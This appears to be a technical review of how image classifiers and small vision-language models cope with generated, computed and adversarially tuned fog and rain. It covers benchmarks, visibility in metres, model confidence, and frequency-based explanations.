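The supplement to CNS-Bench plots separate accuracy curves and failure points for heavy fog and heavy smog, but its results tables for the 40-odd classifiers average over all 14 shifts. A ResNet-50's average accuracy across those shifts fell from 91 percent at scale 0 to 72 percent at scale 2.5.

To compare classifiers, Dünkel and colleagues add up the extra errors at each scale and divide by the extra errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

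relative error = Σ_s [E(s) − E(0)] / Σ_s [E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet(0)]

E(s) is the error rate at scale s. They average the result over the shifts, so a classifier with a relative error of 0.5 loses about half as much accuracy as AlexNet. The table gives their figures for classifiers of broadly similar size.

| Classifier | Training | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet labels | 0.926 |
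| ResNet-152 | ImageNet labels | 0.790 |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet labels | 0.686 |
| DeiT3 | ImageNet labels, newer recipe | 0.610 |
| VMamba | ImageNet labels | 0.574 |
| ViT | Larger labelled set, then ImageNet | 0.722 |
| ViT | MAE, then ImageNet labels | 0.732 |
| ViT | MoCo v3, then ImageNet labels | 0.669 |
| ViT | DINO, then ImageNet labels | 0.636 |

VMamba, a state-space model that passes information along a sequence of image patches, lost the least accuracy among the five designs trained only on ImageNet labels. But for these shifts, training seems to matter at least as much as design. DeiT3 is essentially a ViT with better training, and that training alone cut the relative error from 0.926 to 0.610, within 0.036 of VMamba's.

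MAE, MoCo v3 and DINO are self-supervised pretraining methods, in which a network learns from pictures without labels, for example by filling in missing patches. All three made the ViT more robust. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that such pretraining helps more than a larger labelled set. Their figures support this conclusion for MoCo v3 and DINO, but MAE helped very slightly less than the larger set. The supplement gives DINO's relative error as 0.676 instead of 0.636, which would put it just behind MoCo v3.

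Larger networks generally lost less accuracy, which Dünkel and colleagues attribute to these networks' higher accuracy on unshifted images. After correcting for this, they found that ConvNeXt did better than DeiT3, so the ranking of architectures also depends on the measure.

These results don't show which classifier to use in fog. More than half of the shifts are styles, such as plush toys and tattoos, and a classifier that recognises objects well in those styles may not do so in fog. Dünkel and colleagues found that the ranking of the classifiers changed between shifts, and sometimes between scales of the same shift.

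### When the animal disappears

A generated image can match "red fox in heavy fog" more closely if the fog thickens until no fox is visible. The image is then out-of-class, but any answer other than "red fox" still counts as an error. This risk grows with the scale, so an unfiltered test would show accuracy falling as the fog thickens even if the classifier recognised every visible fox.

Dünkel and colleagues measured how often generated pictures stopped being clear examples of their category as snow or cartoon style increased. They generated 24,000 pictures and discarded every series in which the unshifted picture was already doubtful. Classifiers and CLIP agreed on most of the rest, and graduate students labelled the roughly 2,700 hard cases, with two people judging each picture. About 2 percent of pictures were unclear at a shift scale of 1.0, rising to 8 percent at 1.5, 16 percent at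 2.0 and 29 percent at 2.5. In some of the unclear pictures the object was only partly recognisable, and in others it was missing.

Earlier filters, including the one that Vendrow and colleagues used to check for the object, relied on CLIP's match between the picture and the category name. But CLIP may give a fox in fog a lower score for "a picture of a red fox" even when a person can see the fox clearly. Dünkel and colleagues therefore combined four scores. Two compare the picture with text, one using the category alone and the other using the category and the shift. The other two compare it with the unshifted picture from the same series, using image features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without captions. The filter discards a picture if at least two of the four scores are too low.

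| Filter | Out-of-class images removed | Good images removed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text match only | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| Four scores combined | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The two filters catch nearly the same share of bad pictures, but the CLIP-only filter also discards 36% of the good ones, compared with 12% for the other filter. The good pictures it discards are disproportionately the hard ones, which are the most useful for testing robustness.

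Suppose a test set has 130 foggy pictures, 100 with a visible fox and 30 without. The classifier fails on 20 of the 100, so its true failure rate is 20 percent. Without a filter, the test would also count the 30 empty pictures as errors and overstate the failure rate as 50 out of 130, or 38 percent. A CLIP-only filter with the error rates in the table would remove 27 empty pictures and 36 with a visible fox. If the classifier had failed on 15 of those 36, the remaining 67 pictures would include 5 real failures and 3 empty pictures counted as errors, and the test would understate the failure rate as 12 percent.

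To check the finished benchmark, Dünkel and colleagues showed people 300 random pictures, of which only 3 (1 percent) were out-of-class. This is reassuring for the benchmark as a whole, but with 14 shifts and six scales, a random sample of 300 would contain only three or four pictures of fog at the highest setting, where a fox is most likely to vanish. The labelled pictures used to choose the filter didn't include fog, so the filter's error rates may differ for fog.

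The benchmark also has the same number of pictures at every scale, which suggests that a series is kept only if all six pictures pass. If so, foxes that vanish in the thickest fog would also be missing from the thinner fog, and the remaining ones would be easier to classify than average. Consistent with this, ResNet-50 got 91 percent of the unshifted pictures right, compared with 80 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but Dünkel and colleagues found that their choice of 100 categories also raised accuracy on the unshifted pictures.

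The filter probably gives some classifiers an advantage too. A large version of CLIP had the lowest relative error, 0.228, and its accuracy fell only from 87 to 82 percent. CLIP may well be robust because its training pictures are so varied, but a picture is also more likely to pass the filter if CLIP can match it to its category, which is almost the same task as the test. DINOv2, which also did well, supplied another of the filter's scores.

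Only Vendrow and colleagues give a figure of this kind for fog. Of their pictures of various categories "in the fog", 59.3 percent passed their filters, compared with 92.6 percent of pictures with no shift. A foggy picture also had to show enough fog to pass, and the threshold for the object was strict enough to reject a fifth of ImageNet's own photographs, so the gap does not mean that a third of the foggy pictures had lost their object. The pass rate was 48.3 percent for rain and 73.2 percent for snow.

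In studies that don't filter their images, such as the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the failure rate on foggy pictures partly reflects the generator's errors. Their follow-up with 48 images didn't even use the weak CLIP bonus from the search. If 29 percent of those images had lost the animal, as at the strongest setting in the snow and cartoon test, that would be 14 pictures. Even if all 14 were among the classifier's 35 errors, it would still have failed on 21 of the other 34 pictures, or 62 percent. Missing animals at that rate wouldn't account for the high failure rate, but the real rate for Midjourney is unknown.

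Pictures from the search are more likely to lack the animal, because the search selects for errors. Suppose 5 in every 100 random pictures lack the animal, and the classifier gets those 5 wrong along with 25 of the other 95. Pictures without the animal are then 5 percent of the total but 17 percent of the errors, and each generation of the search can raise their share further.

### Editing one phrase of a caption

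An older approach, *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), starts with a real photograph. One model writes a caption for it, and a language model changes one aspect of the caption, such as the background or an adjective. Stable Diffusion then redraws the photograph to match the new caption while keeping the rest of the picture as close to the original as possible. Automatic checks reject edits that change the object's name or produce a poor picture.

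Prabhu and colleagues tested this on 15 ImageNet categories, including dog sleds, seat belts and howler monkeys, for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on the surroundings. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.9 percent on the original photographs to 74.0 percent on the edited ones, and three other classifiers lost between 4 and 8 percentage points. As a control, they had Stable Diffusion redraw the photographs without any edit. ResNet-50's accuracy didn't change, which is good evidence that the redrawing itself didn't cause the drop.

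Edited pictures that no longer show the labelled object could still explain much of the drop. Fifteen people examined 50 of the edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95 percent. If the other 5 percent had lost their object, and ResNet-50 had previously classified four in five of them correctly, they would account for about 4 of the 5.8 points. The sample was small, so the true share of pictures without their object could easily be smaller or larger. Part of the drop may also come from a difference in categories, because the original set was balanced and the edited set contained more pictures of some categories than of others.

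LANCE has no separate result for weather. Its language model could add rain or snow to a scene, but Prabhu and colleagues counted such edits as background changes, along with moves to a beach or a coffee shop. Background edits changed the classifiers' confidence more than any other type, but people also rated them the least successful at making the requested change. The closest result to fog is one picture of a dog sled that ResNet-50 no longer recognised after an edit added mist. Prabhu and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from single pictures.

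Mozumder and colleagues edit pictures with a newer model, then use a vision-language model to describe what changed, which can expose changes that nobody requested. One of their tests used a network that finds large rocks in pictures from NASA's Mars rovers. General weather edits caused no failures in 1,000 pictures, but the network missed rocks when the researchers specifically requested a dust storm. LANCE's combined figure for backgrounds could hide a similar difference between mist and sunshine.

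## Computed fog: how dense it must be before models fail

Computed fog is added directly to an existing photograph, so nothing else in the scene changes. If the program follows the fog equation, the fog also has a known visibility range in metres, which a Midjourney prompt can't provide. Most published results, however, come from a simpler kind of computed fog that doesn't depend on distance.

### ImageNet-C's fractal haze

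Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the ImageNet-C test set in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They made it by distorting ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways, including blur, noise, snow and fog, at five severities each. They asked researchers not to train on these distortions, so that the test would measure how well a classifier copes with conditions new to it.

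The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, a method for drawing clouds. It starts with brightness values at the corners of a square and sets the centre to their average plus a random amount. It fills in the middle of each side in a similar way, then repeats both steps on smaller and smaller squares with smaller random amounts. This produces a different patchy cloud for every photograph. The program adds the cloud to the photograph and scales the result back to the normal range of brightness, which reduces the photograph's own contrast.

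This computed fog removes the same share of contrast at every distance, so a horse five metres away fades as much as the mountain behind it. Real fog would hide the mountain and barely dull the horse, and may even make a nearby animal easier to pick out by removing the background.

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each classifier against AlexNet:

corruption error = 100 × Σ_s E(s) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s)

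where E(s) is the error rate at severity s. In fog, VGG-19 scored 75 and ResNet-50 scored 66. These aren't error rates. A score of 66 means that ResNet-50 made 66 errors for every 100 that AlexNet made. On clear photographs it made only 55 for every 100 (23.9 percent wrong against 43.5), so its lead was smaller in fog.

Training also affects fog scores. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) recorded scores from 42 to 118 for networks trained in different ways. They also compared ImageNet-C's blur with real blurry photographs and found that networks ranked similarly on both, but they made no such comparison for fog.

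More recent tests usually report plain accuracy. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026), DeiT-S, a small transformer choosing among 100 ImageNet categories, got 68.0 percent of pictures right at fog severity 1 and 38.3 percent at severity 5. The paper's new model got 70.2 and 43.1 percent. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives CLIP's accuracy in ImageNet-C fog as 37.0 percent. CLIP did worse on 13 of the other 14 kinds of damage.

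Other results look much more reassuring. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), a large CLIP model lost 3.7 percentage points in fog and got 88.3 percent right, while a classifier built on DINOv2 lost 3.2 points and got 90.9 percent. Both results apparently come from Food101, a collection of food photographs.

One could use these figures to argue that fog is a serious problem or that it hardly matters. The tests use different models and categories, and a severity number doesn't measure how far anyone could see.

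### Fog measured in metres

Fauzan and Surya replaced the numbered severities with the fog equation. They took 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, choosing only those with a vehicle or another outdoor object so that fog was plausible. The equation requires the distance to every pixel, which ordinary photographs don't record, so they estimated it with Depth Anything V2, a network that infers distances from a single picture. Half of the photographs had a median depth of more than 13.8 metres. They fogged each photograph at eight visibility ranges, halving from 250 metres down to 1.95 metres.

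Fauzan and Surya drew a red box around one object in each picture and asked, "What is the object inside the red box?", with four possible answers. They added the box after the fog, so the box stayed clear. The wrong answers named objects that were not in the photograph. They also made each kind of object about as likely to be a wrong answer as the right one, so a model couldn't score well by always choosing the most common object. As a check, they gave the models a plain grey picture with a red box. The models got 24 to 30 percent right, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

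They tested five vision-language models with public weights. Each has two to five billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table lists the share of correct answers.

| Visibility range | Qwen3-VL-2B | InternVL3.5-2B | SmolVLM2-2.2B | Gemma-4-E2B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 98% | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 95% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 89% | 81% | 87% | 93% |
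| 15.6 m | 74% | 67% | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 31% | 28% | 36% | 41% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 24% | 25% | 28% | 31% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 24% | 25% | 29% | 31% |

Compared with their accuracy without fog, no model lost more than one point at 250 or 125 metres, or more than three points at 62.5 metres. Most of the accuracy loss came between 31.3 and 7.8 metres.

Fauzan and Surya summarise each column by the visibility at which accuracy is halfway between its value without fog and chance. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 99 percent without fog and chance is 25 percent, so its halfway accuracy is 62 percent. It scored 74 percent at a visibility of 15.6 metres and 38 percent at 7.8, and interpolating between the two gives 12.4 metres. The other models reached their halfway accuracies between 12.1 and 15.9 metres.

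Visibility that poor is far below the 1,000-metre threshold for fog in weather forecasts. If the computed fog is realistic, these models would answer this kind of question almost as well in ordinary thick fog, with visibility of 100 or 200 metres, as on a clear day.

### Is there anything left to recognise?

A model that can't name an object in fog has made a mistake only if the picture still shows the object. The fog equation can help to settle this. For an object 13.8 metres away, the transmission is

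t = exp(−3.912 × 13.8 / V)

which gives about 0.42 at a visibility range of 62.5 metres, 0.013 at 12.4 metres and 0.001 at 7.8 metres.

An image file stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding erases any difference that is small enough. Suppose the object has one perfectly black patch and one perfectly white patch, the greatest contrast it could have. The table lists the values the file would store for them, calculated with Fauzan and Surya's fog brightness of 0.8 and the standard conversion from light to pixel values.

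| Visibility range | Light that gets through | Black patch | White patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5 m | 42% | 181 | 242 |
| 12.4 m | 1.3% | 230 | 231 |
| 7.8 m | 0.1% | 231 | 231 |

At 62.5 metres the patches differ by 61 steps, and anyone could tell them apart. At 7.8 metres they have the same value, so the picture contains no trace of the object and no person or program could identify it.

The 12.4-metre case is less clear-cut. A program might in principle recover an outline from a difference of one step, but a person would almost certainly see only grey, because the object is beyond the visibility range.

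By the same calculation, even black and white end up less than one step apart beyond about one and a quarter times the visibility range. At a visibility of 1.95 metres, nearly everything more than 2.4 metres from the camera is invisible, so it isn't surprising that the models did no better at that visibility than on a grey rectangle.

Qwen3-VL-2B still got 62 percent right at a visibility of 12.4 metres because many of the boxed objects were closer than 13.8 metres, the typical depth of a whole scene including its background. At that visibility, an object five metres away keeps 21 percent of its contrast.

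Much of the collapse in accuracy therefore reflects objects vanishing from the pictures. Nobody has measured how much, because Fauzan and Surya didn't ask people the same questions. The best evidence of adversarial failures would be a range of visibility in which people do well and models do badly, but there is little sign of one here. At a visibility of 31.3 metres, where an object at the typical depth keeps 18 percent of its contrast, the models had lost between four and nine points of accuracy. If people would have lost almost none, those losses are real failures, but they are still far smaller than the 42 percent failure rate that Zhu and colleagues found for photographs with their common attributes.

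### What a severity of 5 means in metres

Fauzan and Surya also applied ImageNet-C's fog to the same photographs and worked out what visibility each severity corresponds to. For every photograph and severity, they searched for the physical fog that left the same contrast. The table gives the results alongside DeiT-S's accuracy on ImageNet pictures.

| Severity | Contrast kept | Median equivalent visibility | Five small VLMs | DeiT-S |
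|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 110 m | 89–98% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 33% | 82 m | 89–99% | 62.4% |
| 3 | 28% | 67 m | 89–98% | 53.5% |
| 4 | 28% | 65 m | 87–98% | 49.4% |
| 5 | 24% | 55 m | 85–97% | 38.3% |

Every vision-language model stayed within five points of its accuracy without fog, even at severity 5. A benchmark with only these five levels would make the models look robust to fog and miss the collapse at 12 to 16 metres. This may partly explain why heavy fog did so little harm in VLM-RobustBench, which also uses numbered severities.

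The figures in metres are approximate. Fauzan and Surya had planned to match the fogs by the spread of brightness in each picture. That method gave an equivalent visibility of 128 metres at severity 1 and 152 metres at severity 5, as if the fog were getting thinner, because ImageNet-C's clouds add light and dark patches of their own. They instead measured how much of the original picture's contrast survives. Even with this measure, the equivalent visibility fell steadily from severity 1 to severity 5 in only 52 percent of photographs. At severity 5, it ranged from 33 to 96 metres for the middle half of the photographs.

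Much of that variation comes from distance. ImageNet-C removes the same share of contrast from a close-up as from a landscape, but real fog would have to be much denser to do this to a close-up. The contrast lost depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility. If severity 5 equals 55 metres of visibility for a scene at 13.8 metres, it equals about 8 metres for a squirrel two metres from the camera, and few people take such photographs in fog that dense. ImageNet has many close-ups, so its severity 5 may represent much thicker fog than the 55-metre visibility in the table implies.

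That may be one reason why DeiT-S did so much worse than the vision-language models. Its task was also harder, because it had to choose among 100 categories, some of them very similar, while the vision-language models had only four options, three of which named things that weren't in the scene. Telling a bus from a bench takes less detail than telling two breeds of dog apart. The vision-language models are also far larger and were trained on many more images. There is therefore no single visibility at which models fail. The 12 to 16 metres apply to easy questions about scenes of this depth, and a classifier that has to separate similar species would presumably fail in thinner fog.

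Severities 3 and 4 keep the same share of contrast and differ only in how rough the cloud is. From severity 3 to 4, DeiT-S lost 4.1 points and the new model in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* lost 3.6. The cloud's texture must therefore cause some of the errors, and a uniform bank of fog has no such texture. A poor score on ImageNet-C's fog can mean that a classifier needs strong contrast or that patchy clouds interfere with its predictions.

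### Confidence without a picture

Mistakes in thick fog would be less dangerous if a model's confidence fell with its accuracy, because software could ignore the answer or hand over to a person. Fauzan and Surya measured confidence in two ways. Internal confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four answers add up to 1. Stated confidence is the number the model writes, from 0 to 100, when the prompt asks how sure it is. Both appear below on a scale from 0 to 1, for a visibility range of 1.95 metres.

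| Model | Correct | Internal confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 24% | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 29% | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31% | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 25% | 0.38 | no usable number |

Four of the models were guessing, while their internal confidence averaged between 0.68 and 0.84. SmolVLM2's confidence fell along with its accuracy, but it was too low from the start. At 62.5 metres, the model got 86 percent of answers right with an average confidence of 0.70.

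Fauzan and Surya express the delay between falling accuracy and falling confidence as a ratio of visibilities. For the four confident models, confidence had not dropped halfway to chance by 1.95 metres, so it lags behind accuracy by a factor of at least 6.2 (12.1 divided by 1.95). That figure depends on where Fauzan and Surya stopped adding fog. On the plain grey picture, the four models still had internal confidences of 0.69 to 0.84, almost the same as at 1.95 metres and above the halfway mark, so no amount of extra fog would have brought their confidence down that far.

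Internal confidence is still useful in thinner fog. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from Qwen3-VL-2B, the right answer has the higher confidence 98 percent of the time at 62.5 metres and 89 percent at 15.6 metres. At 1.95 metres this falls to 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore work worst in the densest fog, where it is most needed. In the murkiest pictures, including a set in which Fauzan and Surya simulated water instead of fog, Qwen3-VL-2B was right only 45 percent of the time when its confidence was 0.9 or more.

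Asking for caution didn't help either. Fauzan and Surya tested two models on 300 of the photographs with an added instruction to give a low number if the image was too unclear. At 1.95 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.96, while InternVL3.5-2B's fell only from 0.94 to 0.90.

### Why "I cannot tell" worked better

In another version of the test, the models could also choose a fifth answer, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". The four confident models chose it for 1 to 4 percent of questions without fog, 8 to 12 percent at 62.5 metres, and 85 to 97 percent at 7.8 metres. These models had been highly confident in a wrong answer, but usually gave no answer when they had the option.

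The way Fauzan and Surya calculate internal confidence probably explains part of this. With four answers, all of the probability must go to object names. If a model slightly favours one letter or one kind of object when the image gives no useful information, it will show some confidence even for a grey rectangle, and a strong preference will look like near certainty. The fifth answer is the only one that fits such a picture, so it can take the probability that would otherwise go to a guess.

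The wording of the option also mattered for Qwen3-VL-2B. When the fifth answer was "I don't know", the model chose it for 53 percent of questions at 7.8 metres, compared with 85 percent for the longer version, which included "the image is too unclear". It may have chosen the longer version more often because, unlike "I don't know", that version describes something visible, and these models learn to match descriptions to pictures. But the wording made little difference to Gemma-4-E2B, so this explanation can't hold equally for every model.

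The option can also make a model withhold correct answers. At 15.6 metres, Qwen3-VL-4B chose "I cannot tell" for 64 percent of questions, although it got 74 percent right when it had to name an object. So for at least 38 percent of all questions (64 + 74 − 100), it chose "I cannot tell" but named the right object when it had to, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. SmolVLM2 chose "I cannot tell" for 96 percent of questions even when the images had no fog.

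The "I cannot tell" option also worked badly with yes-or-no questions. When Fauzan and Surya asked whether the boxed object was a bus, for example, the four confident models chose "I cannot tell" at most 10 percent of the time at 7.8 metres. By 1.95 metres they answered "No" to nearly everything, even when the correct answer was "Yes". Perhaps "No" took the place of "I cannot tell", but the difference between the two matters greatly for software that checks whether there is a pedestrian on the road ahead.

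Fauzan and Surya suggest that a separate program could estimate visibility first and stop the model from answering in thick fog. They didn't test this.

The study has several limitations. Its distances are all estimates from Depth Anything V2. If that model made everything look half as far away as it was, the halfway points would move from 12–16 metres to 24–32, though the order of events would stay the same. The computed fog is equally dense throughout and causes no blur. Gemma-4-E2B was tested on only the first 600 photographs and Qwen3-VL-4B on only the first 400. The study didn't include the largest models of 2026, which may well be better at recognising when a picture is too unclear. The work has not yet been peer-reviewed.

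### Fog and rain designed to deceive

The results so far are averages over fog that nobody adjusted to cause errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich define this kind of robustness as

E_{c∼C} [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

which is the probability that the classifier f gives the right label y to a picture x after a distortion c, averaged over the distortions C in proportion to how often they occur. Two attacks from 2026 search for the most misleading weather instead, and their failure rates are much higher.

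FogFool, the method in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, mixes a random computed cloud with an aerial photograph, then adjusts the cloud in 20 small gradient steps. The final picture is 60 percent fog and 40 percent photograph. Distance matters less here than in a photograph taken at ground level, because a camera looking straight down is about equally far from everything below it.

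The researchers tested it on eight networks and two collections of aerial images, with 21 and 44 categories such as harbours, forests and golf courses. The adjusted clouds changed the labels of 96.79 percent of the images in the smaller collection that the networks had labelled correctly without fog, and 99.96 percent of those in the larger one.

They also measured accuracy with fog of the same strength before tuning its pattern, a comparison many such studies omit. Most of the networks kept more than 90 percent of their normal accuracy, so one that usually gets 95 percent of images right would still have got more than 85 percent right. Accuracy dropped sharply only when fog made up more than 60 percent of the picture. Fog of the same strength can therefore have little effect on networks or make them mislabel nearly every image, depending on whether someone has tuned its pattern.

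The tuning changes the cloud only slightly. Each step changes a point by at most 1/255, so 20 steps change it by at most 20/255. Mixing the cloud into the picture reduces this to at most 0.6 × 0.8 × 20/255, or 9.6/255 (the 0.8 comes from a fixed amount of white that the program blends into the cloud). Ordinary pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 have a limit of 8/255. FogFool is therefore fairly close to a conventional pixel attack on an already foggy picture, although it smooths its changes a little so that they look natural.

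A test with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, is consistent with this. After strong compression, FogFool's success rate against ResNet-50 in the smaller collection fell from 96.62 to 30.1 percent. Compression doesn't remove fog from a photograph, so most of the model's failures must have depended on details of the pattern. But part of the effect survived a different clean-up method, which smooths the picture. FogFool still succeeded 68.3 percent of the time against DenseNet-121, compared with 22.8 percent for a standard pixel attack.

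Clouds that the program tuned against three networks at once also misled five others, on 51.58 percent of images in the smaller collection and 83.74 percent in the larger one. Some of these errors presumably come from the fog itself, since untuned fog causes a few, but the rest show that the networks share weaknesses.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to test vision-language models with rain in *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*. Their program first lays a fixed layer of rain over a photograph and adjusts only how visible it is. In the second stage, it adjusts the brightness, number, length, width, direction and blur of the drops, and adds soft patches of light. Like the prompt search by Zhu and colleagues, this stage needs no gradients and builds new settings from the most misleading ones.

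They used 300 COCO photographs from 30 categories and four models of the CLIP type.

| Model | Clear photographs | After the rain attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 35% |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 42% |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 58% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 54% |

The altered pictures also misled models that answer questions or write captions, although Hu and colleagues hadn't tuned the rain for those tasks. Accuracy on questions fell by 27 to 33 points across six models. Caption scores fell by 22 to 34 points, but these are harder to interpret because one of the three criteria GPT-4o used to grade captions was how confident they sounded. Words such as "maybe" lowered the mark, so a suitably cautious caption of a murky picture would have been penalized.

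Hu and colleagues compare their attack with clear photographs and with three other attacks, but not with untuned rain. The closest thing to a control is the first stage of their attack, which fixes the pattern of rain and adjusts only its strength. This stage fooled Meta-CLIP on at most 12.7 percent of pictures. That is probably higher than the rate for ordinary rain of similar strength, because the program chose the strength separately for each picture to mislead the model.

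The patches of light also lower accuracy. Without them, the loss shrank from 62 to 36 points for OpenCLIP and from 56 to 45 for Meta-CLIP. Rain can come with uneven light, but that light isn't positioned to maximize a particular model's chance of confusing, say, a dog with a sheep.

Someone who can edit satellite images before they reach a classifier could use FogFool, so its success rate matters for security. Hu and colleagues' program could also estimate the average harm from computed rain if it chose settings at random, weighted by how often such rain falls, and counted the errors.

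## Spatial frequency as an explanation

Some networks lose much more accuracy than others in the same simulated fog. Since 2019, one explanation has been spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness varies across an image. Fog mainly alters the slow variations, so a network that relies heavily on them should do badly in fog.

### Four pixels in fog

Any picture is the sum of its average brightness and many patterns that vary across it at different rates. A row of four pixels can show this.

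| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Slow pattern | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Fast pattern | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Sum (clear picture) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Same row in fog | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A slow pattern can make the left half of a picture brighter than the right, and a fast one alternates in brightness from pixel to pixel. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of every such pattern in a picture.

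The last row is for fog that lets half the light through and has a brightness of 0.8, so the fog equation halves each value and adds 0.4. The average rises from 0.3 to 0.55. The slow pattern shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 and the fast one from 0.1 to 0.05, so both lose half their strength.

Researchers class fog as a low-frequency change because subtracting the clear picture from the foggy one leaves a mostly low-frequency difference. Low-frequency patterns are much stronger than high-frequency ones in photographs, so halving both takes more away from the low-frequency ones. Scattered light adds to this difference because it either brightens the whole picture evenly or increases gradually with distance.

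### What noise training costs in fog

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposed the frequency explanation for a puzzling result. Adversarial training and training on pictures with random noise added to every pixel both made networks better at recognising noisy pictures and many blurred ones, but worse at recognising pictures with fog or altered contrast.

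To measure a network's sensitivity to each frequency, they added one wave pattern at a time to the test pictures:

X′ = X + r · v · U

X is the original picture and U is a wave with a single frequency and direction. The number v sets the wave's strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random. On CIFAR-10, the chosen v changes a typical pixel by about an eighth of the range from black to white. A heat map shows the error rate for each wave.

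The ordinary network made many errors with waves of every frequency except the lowest. Noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. When Yin and colleagues added noise from only a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

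The table shows the three networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with computed damage, averaged over five severities.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| Altered contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
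| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |

Noise training lowered accuracy in fog by 18 points, and very little of that drop comes from the network's slightly lower accuracy on undamaged pictures. Adversarial training lowered it by 17 points, but that network was already 9 points less accurate without fog, so about half of its deficit is unrelated to fog. Noise training had a similar effect on ImageNet, where it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on noisy pictures from 44.9 to 69.6 percent and lowered its accuracy in fog from 57.2 to 47.4 percent.

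Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) reported stronger evidence against adversarial training in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. On 25 ImageNet categories, fog of severity 2 reduced their ordinary network's accuracy from 84.6 to 44.6 percent and their adversarially trained network's from 81.8 to 13.7 percent. Adversarial training may therefore have contributed to the poor results of the adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models in the 2026 audit, although the audit had no separate result for fog.

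Yin and colleagues also used filters to test the explanation. They trained and tested an ImageNet network on pictures with the high frequencies removed, which forced it to use low ones, and its accuracy in fog was only 40.3 percent. A network that never received the very lowest frequencies got 64.6 percent, 7 points better than the ordinary network. This fits the explanation well, but the equivalent filter on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy in fog by about 2 points.

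The explanation is much less helpful for ordinary networks, which in these tests were most accurate under changes at the lowest frequencies. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was more accurate in fog than with any other damage except altered brightness. The ordinary ImageNet network was 57.2 percent accurate in fog, compared with an average of 50.9 percent across 12 kinds of damage. ResNet-101, the main target of the prompt search, was apparently also an ordinary network, so a special weakness at low frequencies is unlikely to explain its failures, even those in fog.

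Papers also apply labels such as "high-frequency" differently. Yin and colleagues count blur as a high-frequency change because it removes fine detail. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) classifies Gaussian blur as low-frequency, perhaps because blur leaves low frequencies behind.

### Training on noise that matches fog

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", random noise generated to match how much fog typically changes a picture at each frequency. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with this noise and tested it on computed fog.

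| Fog severity | Ordinary training | Training on fog noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% | −5.2 points |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% | −7.6 points |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% | −12.8 points |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% | −19.0 points |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% | −28.0 points |

Training on fog noise made the network worse at classifying foggy images at every severity, and the harm grew as the fog thickened. Yet the heat map showed that the network had become more resistant to added waves at low frequencies, which are the ones fog changes.

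Averaged over the five severities, the network got 75.5 percent right, compared with 71.9 percent for the network trained on ordinary noise and 90.0 percent for the one trained without noise. Matching the noise to fog's frequencies recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost by training on ordinary noise.

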